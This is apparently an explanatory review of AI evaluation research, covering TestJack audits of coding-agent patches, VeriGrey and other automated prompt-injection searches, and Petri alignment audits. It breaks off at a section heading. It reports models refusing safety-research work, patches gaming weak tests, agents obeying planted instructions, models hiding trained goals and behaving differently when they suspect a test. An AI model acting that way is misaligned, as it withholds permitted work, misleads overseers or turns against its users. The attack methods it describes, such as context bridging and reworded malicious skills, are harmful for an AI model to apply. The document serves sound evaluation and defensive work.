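PatchDiff uses differential testing, which means it runs each patch and the reference solution on the same inputs and reports where they behave differently. However, reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined as wrong, and they could not tell whether most of the others were correct.

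A patch can produce a different result from the reference solution and still be correct. Suppose the airline asks a coding agent for a function that rejects cancellations after the deadline. The reference solution rejects them with the message "Too late to cancel", while the agent's patch uses "Deadline passed". If the request didn't specify the wording, a test based on the reference solution alone would wrongly fail the patch.

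Tests based on the task description alone can also be wrong. A language model might assume that the deadline is midnight local time when the airline uses the departure airport's time. Its test would then reject correct patches, and nothing would reveal the mistake.

TestJack uses the description to decide what to test, and the reference solution to check that the expected result is right. Yao and colleagues assume that

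B(T₀) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G),

where B(T₀) is the behaviour that the official tests check, B(P) is the behaviour that the task description P requires, and B(G) is everything the reference solution G does. Faults that escape the official tests lie in B(P) but outside B(T₀). The wording of the error message lies in B(G) but outside B(P), so agents are free to choose it. To count against a patch s, a new test t has to meet three conditions:

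- t checks a requirement of P
- t passes on G
- t fails on s

*CodeHacker* (2026) describes an earlier tool that writes tests against individual submissions to programming contests. Contest problems define exactly which inputs are allowed, so a program can check whether a generated input is valid. Requests for new software features rarely define their requirements so exactly.

### What TestJack does with a patch

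An auditing agent sets up three copies of the project, one with the submitted patch, one with the reference solution and one unchanged. Any official test that passes on the unchanged copy gives no evidence of whether the patch solves the task. The agent then splits the task description into separate requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover.

Next, it inspects the patch for code that the official tests never run and for signs that the patch is tailored to the tests, such as hardcoded expected answers. It also makes small changes to the code to find out which ones the official tests don't detect. For each suspected violation, it writes a test and runs it on both the reference solution and the patch. It keeps the test only if the reference solution passes and the patch fails. It has up to three attempts to write and check its tests.

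A reviewing agent then checks whether the task required the behaviour. It is instructed to rely on the task description and not to infer requirements from the reference solution. It rejects tests that require an unstated error message or a particular internal design. If at least one valid test remains, TestJack counts the patch as refuted. Both agents run on GPT-5.5, so they could misread a description in the same way.

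One of the refuted patches was for Navidrome, a music server. The task description required storing the paths of all cover images for each album in a new database column. GPT-5.6 wrote code to find the images and added a field for their paths to the program's album records, but never created the column. The patch still passed the official test, which checks only that scanning a folder finds `cover.jpg` and doesn't involve the database.

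TestJack's test creates a temporary database, runs the program's own setup steps and checks that the column exists. The reference solution passes this test and the patch fails it. Navidrome's existing tests also fail on the patch, with an error about the missing column, but the benchmark doesn't run them. In this case, running the project's whole test suite would have exposed the fault without a new test.

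### Results on five benchmarks

Yao and colleagues ran TestJack on 4,487 passing patches from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. TestJack refuted 1,545 of them (34.4%). Counting these as failures lowers the success rate across all 8,862 submitted patches from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Passing patches | Refuted | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
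| DeepSWE | 113 | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7%, 25.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4%, 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5%, 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 13 | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7%, 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 2 | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4%, 16.5% |

The overall figures mostly reflect DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the refuted patches. Across the other four benchmarks, TestJack refuted 18.6% of patches. DeepSWE's high rate is surprising because its developers wrote the tasks and tests from scratch, partly to avoid the weak tests that other benchmarks inherit from open-source projects. The study doesn't report results for each model, so it is unclear whether the corrected scores would change the models' ranking.

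SWE-bench Verified has the lowest rate, perhaps because models have memorised solutions. TestJack keeps only tests that the reference solution passes, so it can never refute a patch that reproduces that solution. The same applies if an agent finds the solution online. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Task size may also explain part of the difference in rates, because SWE-Bench Pro's tasks need larger changes, which leave more requirements to miss.

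Yao and colleagues describe several refuted patches in detail, but did not have people check a sample of the 1,545, so nobody knows how many of these refutations are false alarms. Two groups of engineers have examined SWE-Bench Pro separately, and their counts allow a rough comparison. TestJack refuted 219 patches on SWE-Bench Pro, with at most two per task, so these patches come from at least 110 tasks, or 15% of the benchmark. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), five engineers reviewed each suspicious task, and weak tests were the problem they named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 34 tasks because of weak tests, less than 5% of the benchmark.

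Some of TestJack's refutations may therefore be too strict. But both groups mainly examined tasks that an automated check had flagged, and they assigned each task one main fault, so they may have undercounted weak tests. Some gaps in tests are also hard to notice until a faulty patch passes.

### The cheaper version

The full audit of DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon cost an estimated $26,000, or $9 per passing patch. Yao and colleagues also built a cheaper version, which first writes tests for each task from its description and official tests, then audits a few randomly chosen patches. It runs every valid test from these audits on all the other patches for the same task. On the three benchmarks, this recovered 72.4% of the full audit's refutations at 15.4% of the cost, or an estimated $4,037.

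One DeepSWE task asks for a new way to store web cookies in a Python library. Forty-two patches passed the official tests. The tests written in advance exposed bugs in 11 of them, and tests from three audits exposed bugs in another 13. One of the audited patches lost the "Secure" mark when it imported a cookie from an older store, so the program would send a cookie meant for encrypted connections over an unencrypted one. The official tests checked the Secure mark and checked imports of ordinary cookies, but never imported a cookie with the Secure mark.

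The 72.4% recovery rate overstates how well the cheaper version performed, because that version refuted far more patches than the full audit. It refuted 1,863 of the 2,931 passing patches, or 64%, compared with 1,265 for the full audit. Picking 1,863 patches at random would have recovered about 64% of the full audit's refutations. The full audit agreed with only 49.2% of the cheaper version's refutations, compared with about 43% for a random selection.

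The comparison with SWE-ABS has the same problem. SWE-ABS recovered only 9.9% of the full audit's refutations, but it refuted only 8.5% of the patches, so picking the same number of patches at random would have recovered almost as many. The result is therefore weak evidence for Yao and colleagues' conclusion that tests written in advance miss most faults. The cookie example is better evidence for inspecting patches, because it shows a specific fault that the tests written in advance had missed.

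In 947 cases, the shared-test version refuted a patch that the full audit had accepted. Either the full audit missed a real fault, in which case 34.4% is too low, or the shared test was too strict. Yao and colleagues mainly blame vague task descriptions. If a test accepts only one reading of a vague description, the full audit applies it to one patch, while the shared-test version applies it to every patch for the task. Even the Navidrome test could cause this problem, because it looks for a column called `image_files`, the name used in the audited patch. If the description doesn't specify a name, the test would wrongly refute a patch that called the column something else.

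However, the full audit tests each patch differently, so one agent may lose a point for a fault that the audit misses in another agent's patch. Running the same tests on every patch makes comparisons between agents fairer, provided the tests are valid.

### Requirements that the description leaves vague

A task description may not clearly ask for the behaviour that a patch is missing, so Yao and colleagues use a rule to separate such cases. If the auditing agent can quote a passage that states the requirement, TestJack refutes every patch that violates it. If the requirement is only implied, TestJack checks how many models skipped it. A model counts as skipping the requirement if most of its passing patches for the task fail the test. If more than half of the models skip it, TestJack attributes the failures to the description and doesn't refute any patch for missing the requirement.

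For example, one DeepSWE task adds a flag to a scrolling log display that shows whether the display is following the newest entries. The description doesn't define the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. The flag is always false in that case in the reference solution, but all 30 patches set it to true whenever the display was at the end, which is an equally sensible reading. By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have at least one such vague requirement, as do 3 of the 13 SkillsBench tasks and both SWE-Marathon tasks.

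The rule is a reasonable first filter, but it measures what models do rather than what a careful reader would understand. Models may skip a clear requirement because they share a misreading, or because their training rewarded them only for passing tests. TestJack would then dismiss a real fault. It may also refute a patch for differing on a point where most models happened to match the reference solution. The rule also needs patches from several models, but all the patches for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro came from GPT-5.6.

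Even a stated requirement can be unclear. In a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, the program has to move readers' notes from one book record to another, where some clash with existing notes. GPT-5.6's patch abandons the whole move at the first clash and always reports one failure. It passes the official test because that test contains exactly one clash. TestJack refuted the patch with three tests. The first has several clashes, so the patch reports the wrong count. The second includes another note that could have moved but didn't. Yao and colleagues concede that the phrase "one failure" in the description could be read as allowing the program to abandon the whole move, which would make these two tests doubtful. The third test is harder to dispute because it calls a related function directly, and that function still deletes a clashing note, although the description requires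 such notes to be kept.

Dan and colleagues used people to check whether their rewritten SWE-Bench Pro descriptions were clear. They gave each one to an engineer who had seen neither the original description nor the reference solution, and kept it only if that engineer's program passed the hidden tests. A pass shows that a reader can work out what the tests require. This check takes much more human work than TestJack's rule, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the project.

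### Unfair tests and missing reference solutions

TestJack examines only patches that passed, so it can only lower a success rate. Correct patches that an unfair official test rejected still count as failures. There may be many such patches on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in July after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Dan and colleagues found 141 tasks whose tests required something that the description didn't state.

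After the engineers repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 and GPT-5.6 solved 95.5%. In the TestJack study, GPT-5.6 passed only 51.4% of the time on the original tasks, and 36.4% after TestJack's new tests refuted some of its solutions. GPT-5.6 used less reasoning effort and different agent software in that study, so the repairs explain only part of the gap. But 36.4% is probably well below the share of patches that were correct. The 95.5% may be too high, because the engineers fixed task descriptions and grading software but wrote almost no new tests. They discarded tasks whose tests they recognised as weak, but any weak tests they missed are still in the benchmark.

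The method also relies on the reference solution being correct. If the reference solution doesn't do something that the description requires, it fails every valid test of that requirement, and TestJack throws those tests away. Property-based tests have exposed such mistakes in the reference solutions to short programming exercises, and there are more opportunities to make them in larger projects.

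TestJack checks its new tests against a reference solution, which many teams don't have. If the airline asks a coding agent for a feature that nobody has built yet, there is no such solution. The airline could use TestJack on features its developers have already finished, by giving the agent the original request and comparing its patch with their code. For new features, the airline could still have a model list the requirements and write tests for them, but someone would have to check the expected results.

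## VeriGrey: automated search for prompt-injection failures

VeriGrey looks for failures caused by indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. It records which tools the agent calls in one test and uses that record to choose the next test. TestJack uses a similar idea, but it inspects a finished patch before writing a test, while VeriGrey observes a running agent.

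### Planted instructions and AgentDojo

Suppose the airline's agent can read notes that partner hotels attach to a booking. A fraudster with access to a hotel's account writes a note telling the agent to send the refund to a different card. The customer asks only to cancel, but the agent reads the note when it opens the booking to check the fare. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, explain why the agent may obey. The software joins the developer's instructions, the customer's request and the tool results into one sequence of text, and the model can tell where each part came from only by markers within that text.

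Many researchers measure attacks and defences on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with four simulated settings: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals, such as having money sent to their own account. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting originally gave 629 test cases from 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. The current version has more than 900 test cases. After each run, one program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and another checks whether it carried out the attacker's. The designers avoided using a model as the judge because a planted instruction might mislead it as well as the agent. Other researchers use recorded AgentDojo runs to test runtime monitors.

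AgentDojo fixes the tasks and the checks, but testers can supply their own planted text. Debenedetti and colleagues allowed this because a defence can easily block one attack and still fail against another. Their own generic attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best agents of 2024, and in 8% when a second model screened the tool results.

### Why code coverage says little about an agent

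Fuzzing searches for failures automatically by repeatedly altering inputs and running a program on them. A black-box fuzzer detects only whether the program failed. If it alters a booking file at random, it usually breaks the file's format, and the program rejects the file at the first check.

A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which branches of the code each input reached. When an altered file passes the first check and reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps that file and alters it further, even though nothing has failed yet. Over many rounds, the inputs reach deeper into the program. Testers call this grey-box fuzzing because the fuzzer has a limited view of the program's inner workings. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites OSS-Fuzz, a service that has used such methods to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 open-source projects.

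Coverage is a useful guide in ordinary software because each branch stands for a different behaviour, but an agent's decisions happen inside the language model. The airline's agent runs the same few lines of code whether it looks up a booking or cancels one. It sends text to the model, reads the name of a tool in the reply and calls that tool. A single harmless conversation might cover nearly all of this code. VeriGrey therefore uses the sequence of tools the agent calls as its guide, instead of branches.

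### The search loop

Each search takes one user task and all the injection tasks in the same setting.

1. VeriGrey adds a logging layer to the agent's tools, which records the name and arguments of every call.
2. It writes one planted text for each injection task from a standard template, runs the agent on each text and stores the tool sequences.
3. It picks a stored text and decides how many variants to make. The text earns one variant for calling a new tool, one for a new transition from one tool to another, and one for a new sequence as a whole.
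4. A language model writes the variants. It receives the attacker's goal, the user's task, the old text and the tool calls that followed it.
5. The agent runs with each variant in place. If the attacker's goal is met, VeriGrey saves the attack. If not, it stores the variant for further alteration only if the tool sequence is new.

The search ends when every injection task has succeeded once, or after 100 runs of the agent.

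In the airline example, the first planted note might have no effect, so the agent looks up the booking and cancels it as usual. A variant might lead the agent to open the customer's list of saved cards first. The refund still goes to the right card, so a black-box search would record another failed attack. VeriGrey would keep the variant because the agent had not opened the card list before.

VeriGrey may count too many call sequences as new. Zhang and colleagues describe the arguments as part of each recorded call. If the comparison includes them, changing only the date in a search would produce a new sequence, and VeriGrey would keep many trivial variants.

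The fourth step contains the other main idea, which the researchers call context bridging. The model writes each variant so that the attacker's goal appears to be part of the user's task, because models have learned to ignore unrelated instructions.

### Results on AgentDojo

With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey completed 70.7% of the injection tasks, compared with 37.7% for a black-box search. The 33% gain reported in the paper's abstract is a difference in percentage points, and the relative gain is 88%.

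| Model | Black-box search | VeriGrey | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 |

An injection task counts as achieved if it succeeds at least once during the search, so these percentages don't show how often an attack works. A search had 8.7 injection tasks on average, or about 11 runs for each. The table also can't be used to rank the models by safety, because in each search the same model wrote the attacks and ran the agent. Qwen's high rate could mean that it resists attacks poorly or that it writes them well.

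Zhang and colleagues measured what each idea contributes by removing one at a time in tests with GPT-4.1. The success rate fell to 59.6% without feedback from tool sequences and to 44.0% without context bridging. Without the feedback, VeriGrey keeps about two thirds of its gain over the black-box search, so most of the improvement comes from better-written attacks. Feedback matters more for the injection tasks that AgentDojo's designers rated as hard, where it raised the success rate from 21.6% to 43.3%. Many of these tasks take several steps, so feedback showing that an attack got partway is more useful.

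The researchers also tested four defences on about a third of the user tasks, again with GPT-4.1.

| Defence | User tasks solved with no attack | Black-box search succeeds | VeriGrey succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 41.2% | 69.7% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 86.5% | 17.4% | 65.2% |
| Mark tool results as data | 81.0% | 36.4% | 67.6% |
| Stop the run if a detector finds an injection | 50.4% | 5.2% | 21.6% |
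| Allow only the tools that the task needs | 81.7% | 12.8% | 17.4% |

Repeating the request hardly helps against VeriGrey, though a team that used only the black-box search would conclude that it more than halves the risk. The detector blocks many attacks but also stops a large share of ordinary work. Restricting the tools looks best, because a deceived agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. This would do little for the airline, though, because its agent needs the refund tool to handle cancellations, and the fraudster wants to misuse that same tool.

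### Gemini CLI and OpenClaw

Zhang and colleagues then tested two widely used agents. The user asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to fix a bug and run a security scan with a tool that the attacker controlled. The researchers wrote ten goals for the attacker, five of which were hard because they involved files outside the project, such as the user's private keys. With 50 runs for each group of five, VeriGrey achieved nine of the ten goals and the black-box search achieved six. The agent could carry out every action without asking. A user who had to approve each command would have had a chance to stop some of these attacks.

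When the researchers restricted the agent's tools, VeriGrey achieved five goals and the black-box search achieved three, including one it had missed without the restriction. Removing tools is unlikely to make an attack easier, so that new success was probably luck, and repeating either search could easily produce a different count.

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that users extend with "skills", packages of code and instructions that anyone can upload to a public registry. The researchers chose ten malicious skills from 74 that security scanners had flagged. With each of the three models tested, only one of the ten original skills led OpenClaw to do anything malicious. VeriGrey then rewrote the skills, using up to 20 runs for each. All ten rewritten skills worked with Kimi-K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2.

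These results show that a model's refusal of a known malicious skill is weak evidence of how it will respond to a reworded one. The study reports no black-box search on OpenClaw, so the results don't show that tool sequences helped. The skills also varied little in their goals, since eight of the ten were meant to install malicious software.

### AgentVigil and the black-box baseline

The black-box search in these comparisons is a tool that Zhang and colleagues wrote themselves, inspired by AgentVigil, whose code was not public. Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTVIGIL*, assume an attacker who learns only whether each attack succeeded. AgentVigil compensates by testing each planted text on many tasks. A text's score is the share of tasks on which it succeeds, plus a bonus for tasks on which every earlier text failed. To choose the next text to alter, AgentVigil uses a rule called UCB1,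 which in its standard form picks the text with the highest

s + √(2 ln N / n),

where s is the text's score, N is the number of choices made so far and n is how often the search has chosen this text. The second term is large for texts that the search has rarely tried, so a mediocre score doesn't rule them out too early.

On AgentDojo, with o3-mini as the agent's model, handwritten attacks succeeded in 38% of cases. AgentVigil's starting templates succeeded in 63%, and ten rounds of search, each adding three new variants, raised this to 71%. As with VeriGrey, most of the gain came from better-written attacks rather than from how the search chose among them. The five best texts succeeded in 65% of cases on tasks the search had not used. They transferred poorly to some other models, succeeding in 19% of cases with GPT-4o and 4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 25% and 8% for the handwritten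 attacks.

Wang and colleagues also found that the search improved more slowly without the scoring and selection rules, and levelled off early without the starting collection. Zhang and colleagues' black-box tool has none of these. It starts from one standard template, keeps every variant and alters each one once. VeriGrey's 33-point gain is therefore over a simple random search, and AgentVigil itself might have come closer to VeriGrey's result.

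### Newer models and developers' own searches

Frontier models have become much harder to attack. Hofer and colleagues used a search in which GPT-5 wrote the planted texts and GPT-5-mini scored the agent's responses. The most successful version of the search looked for one text that works across many tasks. Its attacks succeeded in 45.2% of runs against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but in only 4.7% against GPT-5.

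A rate of 4.7% per run still leaves many tasks exposed to a persistent attacker. The researchers repeated the search four times and ran each result six times, making 24 runs for each of 80 pairs of user and injection tasks. At least one run succeeded in 30% of the pairs. If every run had an independent 4.7% chance, the figure would be

1 − 0.953²⁴ ≈ 0.69,

or 69%. Successes must therefore cluster, with many pairs resisting every attempt and others failing repeatedly. The attacker's ability also matters. When GPT-5-mini wrote the texts instead, the success rate against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%, although the target was the same.

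Developers can search more thoroughly than outsiders because they can see more of what their models do. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its browser agent. The model can try an attack in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returns the agent's full reasoning and actions, which are far more detailed than a list of tool calls. In one attack the model found, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on such attacks, but expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection.

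OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a later attacker that learned by competing with defending models as they trained. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the new scenarios tested, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts each side made, so part of this gap may be due to GPT-Red making more attempts. GPT-Red also attacked an agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and to cancel another customer's order.

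OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Its strongest version, Sol, now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message. This figure probably overstates the model's resistance, because it was trained against the same attacker. Indirect injections still succeed more often, at average rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for the three versions of GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Outside tests, such as the prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, are a useful check on results like these. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on that benchmark.

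### What a failed search leaves open

An attack that VeriGrey finds is strong evidence of a weakness, because a program has confirmed that the agent did what the attacker wanted. The developer can replay the attack, and repeat it to estimate how often it works. The attack is weaker evidence about how much danger real attackers pose. VeriGrey has access to the user's task, which an outsider may have to guess, and it can run the agent as often as its budget allows without risking detection.

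A search that finds no failures proves much less than one that finds some. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts expose the weakness about 10% of the time and 100 attempts about 63% of the time. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

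Browser agents showed a similar pattern in Cohen's *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (2025). They blocked every simple attack, but by the tenth round of alterations even the best failed in 58% to 74% of cases. These are one researcher's preliminary results, and they don't fit the paper's formula, which predicts about 90% by the tenth round when a strong model writes the attacks.

A larger budget doesn't help a search that tests the wrong part of the agent's input. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) planted the same text either in a tool's output or in its description, which the model reads before choosing a tool. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 8.8% of cases when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 did so in 54.9% of cases with the text in the output and 6.8% with it in the description.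 Among 13 models, 35 of the 78 possible pairs changed order between the rankings for the two placements. For most models, testing only the output missed little, with a median shortfall of 1.4 points, but nobody could have known in advance which models were the exceptions.

The earlier rule for rare failures, that 200 clean runs make a failure rate above 1.5% unlikely, doesn't apply to attackers. It assumes that future runs resemble the tested ones, but an attacker can look for text that the search missed. If VeriGrey fails to divert a refund in 100 runs, the airline has learned only that this search, with this model writing the notes, didn't find a way. It would still be sensible to have the refund tool reject any card the customer didn't pay with, because that check works even when the agent has been deceived.

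## Petri: one model inventing scenarios to audit another

VeriGrey needs a working agent, a list of attackers' goals and a program that checks whether each attack succeeded. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, needs only a short description of a behaviour that worries the tester, such as lying to a user or resisting shutdown. One language model, the auditor, invents a situation in which another model, the target, might behave that way. The auditor plays the user and makes up the result of every tool call the target makes. A judge model then scores the trace.

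### From a seed instruction to a score

The tester's description is called the seed instruction. Anthropic used Petri to study whistleblowing, in which a model reports an organisation's apparent wrongdoing without being asked. The seed instructions made the target an autonomous agent inside a fictional organisation, with a routine task such as summarising documents for a meeting. The evidence of wrongdoing was deep in the files.

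For a seed like this, the auditor makes a plan, writes the target's system prompt (its standing instructions) and defines some tools, perhaps one that opens documents and one that sends emails. The auditor simulates both tools, making up a file's contents when the target opens it and a delivery receipt if the target emails a regulator. If the target refuses the task or remarks that this may be a test, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier message and try something else, so one seed can produce several branches.

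The judge scores the trace in whole numbers from 1 to 10 on several qualities, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and how concerning the behaviour is overall. Researchers usually convert a score x to a scale from 0 to 1 with (x − 1)/9, so a 4 becomes 0.33. They then read the traces with the highest scores.

To find out what drives whistleblowing, Anthropic changed one element of the scenario at a time. On the original version, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest average score, at about 0.8, and GPT-5 the lowest, at about 0.25. Every model scored at or near its lowest when the system prompt no longer gave it freedom to act independently, and GPT-5's score fell below 0.05. Some models tried to report an organisation for putting sugar in candy, which suggests they were following a familiar plot rather than weighing the harm.

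### The first two versions

The October release came with a trial of 14 models on 111 seeds. Average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, just below GPT-5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were among the highest. Anthropic built both the test and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and called the evaluation "very provisional". Sonnet 4.5 often speculated that it might be in a test, and a model that behaves well because it suspects a test gets the same low score as one that would behave well anyway.

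Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, was designed to make such suspicions rarer. A new realism classifier, itself a language model, checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks implausible. The developers also edited the old seeds by hand, adding specific names and places, removing hints that nobody was watching, and making the opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. They added 70 new seeds on subjects such as collusion between agents, bringing the total to 181.

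On Claude models, the edited seeds alone produced a median drop of 21.7% in how often targets mentioned being tested. The classifier alone produced a drop of 37.2%, and the two together 47.3%, so about half of the mentions remained. Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most targets, but several took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. After reading these traces, Anthropic thought the likely reason was that some targets had overlooked the better-hidden evidence, so a lower score may not reflect better behaviour.

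### Use by Anthropic and the UK government

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, it handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, so that other developers would see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the tool as a collaboration with a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

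The institute had already built its own tests on Petri. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They tested GPT-5 and three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. Because the auditor tended to invent suspiciously convenient tools, the researchers gave the target a fixed system prompt and a set of tools modelled on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

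Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but they did find, without looking for it, that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, especially work meant to make models less autonomous. They later saw the same behaviour outside the tests, when Sonnet 4.5 declined to format some text for their study. A program that checked only for sabotage would have passed these runs without recording the refusals.

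### Known behaviours and how many auditors find

To measure what an auditor misses, researchers need targets with known faults. Anthropic built such targets in 2025 to test three auditing agents. One of them, a forerunner of Petri, held hundreds of conversations with each target and looked for anything concerning. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but ten is too few for a precise rate (the 95% Wilson interval is 40% to 89%). VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that the researchers planted the behaviours through system prompts, not by training, and that the agent struggled with subtle ones such as self-promotion. A person still had to read the many traces that the agent flagged.

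The second agent wrote evaluations for specified behaviours. It ran five times for each of ten behaviours, and in 44 of the 50 runs (88%) its evaluation correctly distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The third agent had the hardest job, working out the hidden goal of a model that researchers had trained to conceal it. It succeeded in 13% of attempts on its own and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many parallel runs.

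In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating this work on a larger scale. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia in policy discussions, trained them into versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and then trained the models not to admit to them. Different combinations of training methods produced 56 models. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses, and it counted as successful if any was right.

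With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. When it could also read Petri's traces of the same model, the rate fell to 30.9%. The best tool, which used another model to write many fragments of text for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

Petri helped the agent recognise some behaviours but made it worse at recognising others. With Petri, the agent recognised models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without it. But it recognised models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Petri's standard seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and after reading the summaries, the agent often pursued ideas such as self-preservation instead of asking its own questions. In one case, the summaries described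 the planted behaviour, a model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. The study is evidence that the standard seeds leave gaps, but only weak evidence about what a person could find with well-chosen seeds.

### Auditors that give up and auditors that push

The result of an audit also depends on how hard the auditor tries. In *ANCHOR*, Song and Qi (2026) trained an auditor to play a determined criminal. The auditor tested command-line agents, which run commands and edit files, on illegal tasks drawn from US court records. Another model simulated the applications the agents used, such as email and databases.

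Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every task when asked directly. Haiku and the seven other models eventually complied with all 30 tasks in the trial under the persistent auditor, which could keep trying after each refusal. Among the models with reported conversation lengths, Haiku took the longest to comply, averaging about 20 turns compared with four or five for the others. Song and Qi also gave Petri a stronger auditor model, their tasks and instructions to play a criminal, and the target still refused 82.6% of the time.

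Petri's scores for cooperation with misuse may therefore be too low because its auditor stops trying too soon. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because Petri's developers built it mainly to look for subtler misbehaviour. A refusal rate of 0% after repeated attempts also doesn't measure how the airline's agent would respond to a typical dishonest customer, who might try twice and leave.

An auditor can also push the target too hard. The UK institute instructed the auditor to get the target to sabotage its task unnoticed. The auditor sometimes turned a harmless task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training the model to do students' homework for them, which targets sometimes refused. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports that when ordinary Petri flagged a run of Gemini 3.1 Pro for sabotage, the auditor had often nudged the target towards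 it.

### Judges' scores and people's verdicts

Petri's judges raise many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. When Souly and colleagues read a sample of the runs their judge flagged for sabotage, every one was a false alarm. In most, the target had chosen an inferior method but given a reasonable justification. The Gemini audits had the same problem. In one flagged run, the target left out a test result that would have triggered a safety threshold, but its instructions allowed it to exclude such outliers, and it had disclosed the exclusion in its report.

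Judges can also miss bad behaviour. ANCHOR's judge recorded two runs of GPT-5.2 as refusals, but Song and Qi read them and found that the agent had done the task and described it in safety terms. All their harm scores come from one judge model, and they don't report comparing those scores with human ratings.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, compared judges' scores with human labels for one of Petri's measures. They labelled 65 traces by hand for signs that the target suspected a test. A judge that scored one quality at a time matched these labels better than Petri's default judge, which scores all the qualities in a single call. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 matched the human labels most closely, so the researchers averaged their scores. But at least one judge had flagged each of the 65 traces before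 the comparison, so it can't show how often all the judges miss a suspicion. The researchers did not validate the judges' scores for concerning behaviour.

Using several models reduces the influence of any one of them. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic ran every seed with both a Claude and a GPT auditor and had three judges from different developers score each trace, which gave 1,086 scores per target. This does not remove errors that all three judges share. The judges can also see more of some targets' reasoning than of others'. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' study, they could read Claude Sonnet 4.6's full reasoning but often none of GPT-5.5's, which makes it harder to compare how often the two models suspected they were being tested.

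### How common a behaviour is

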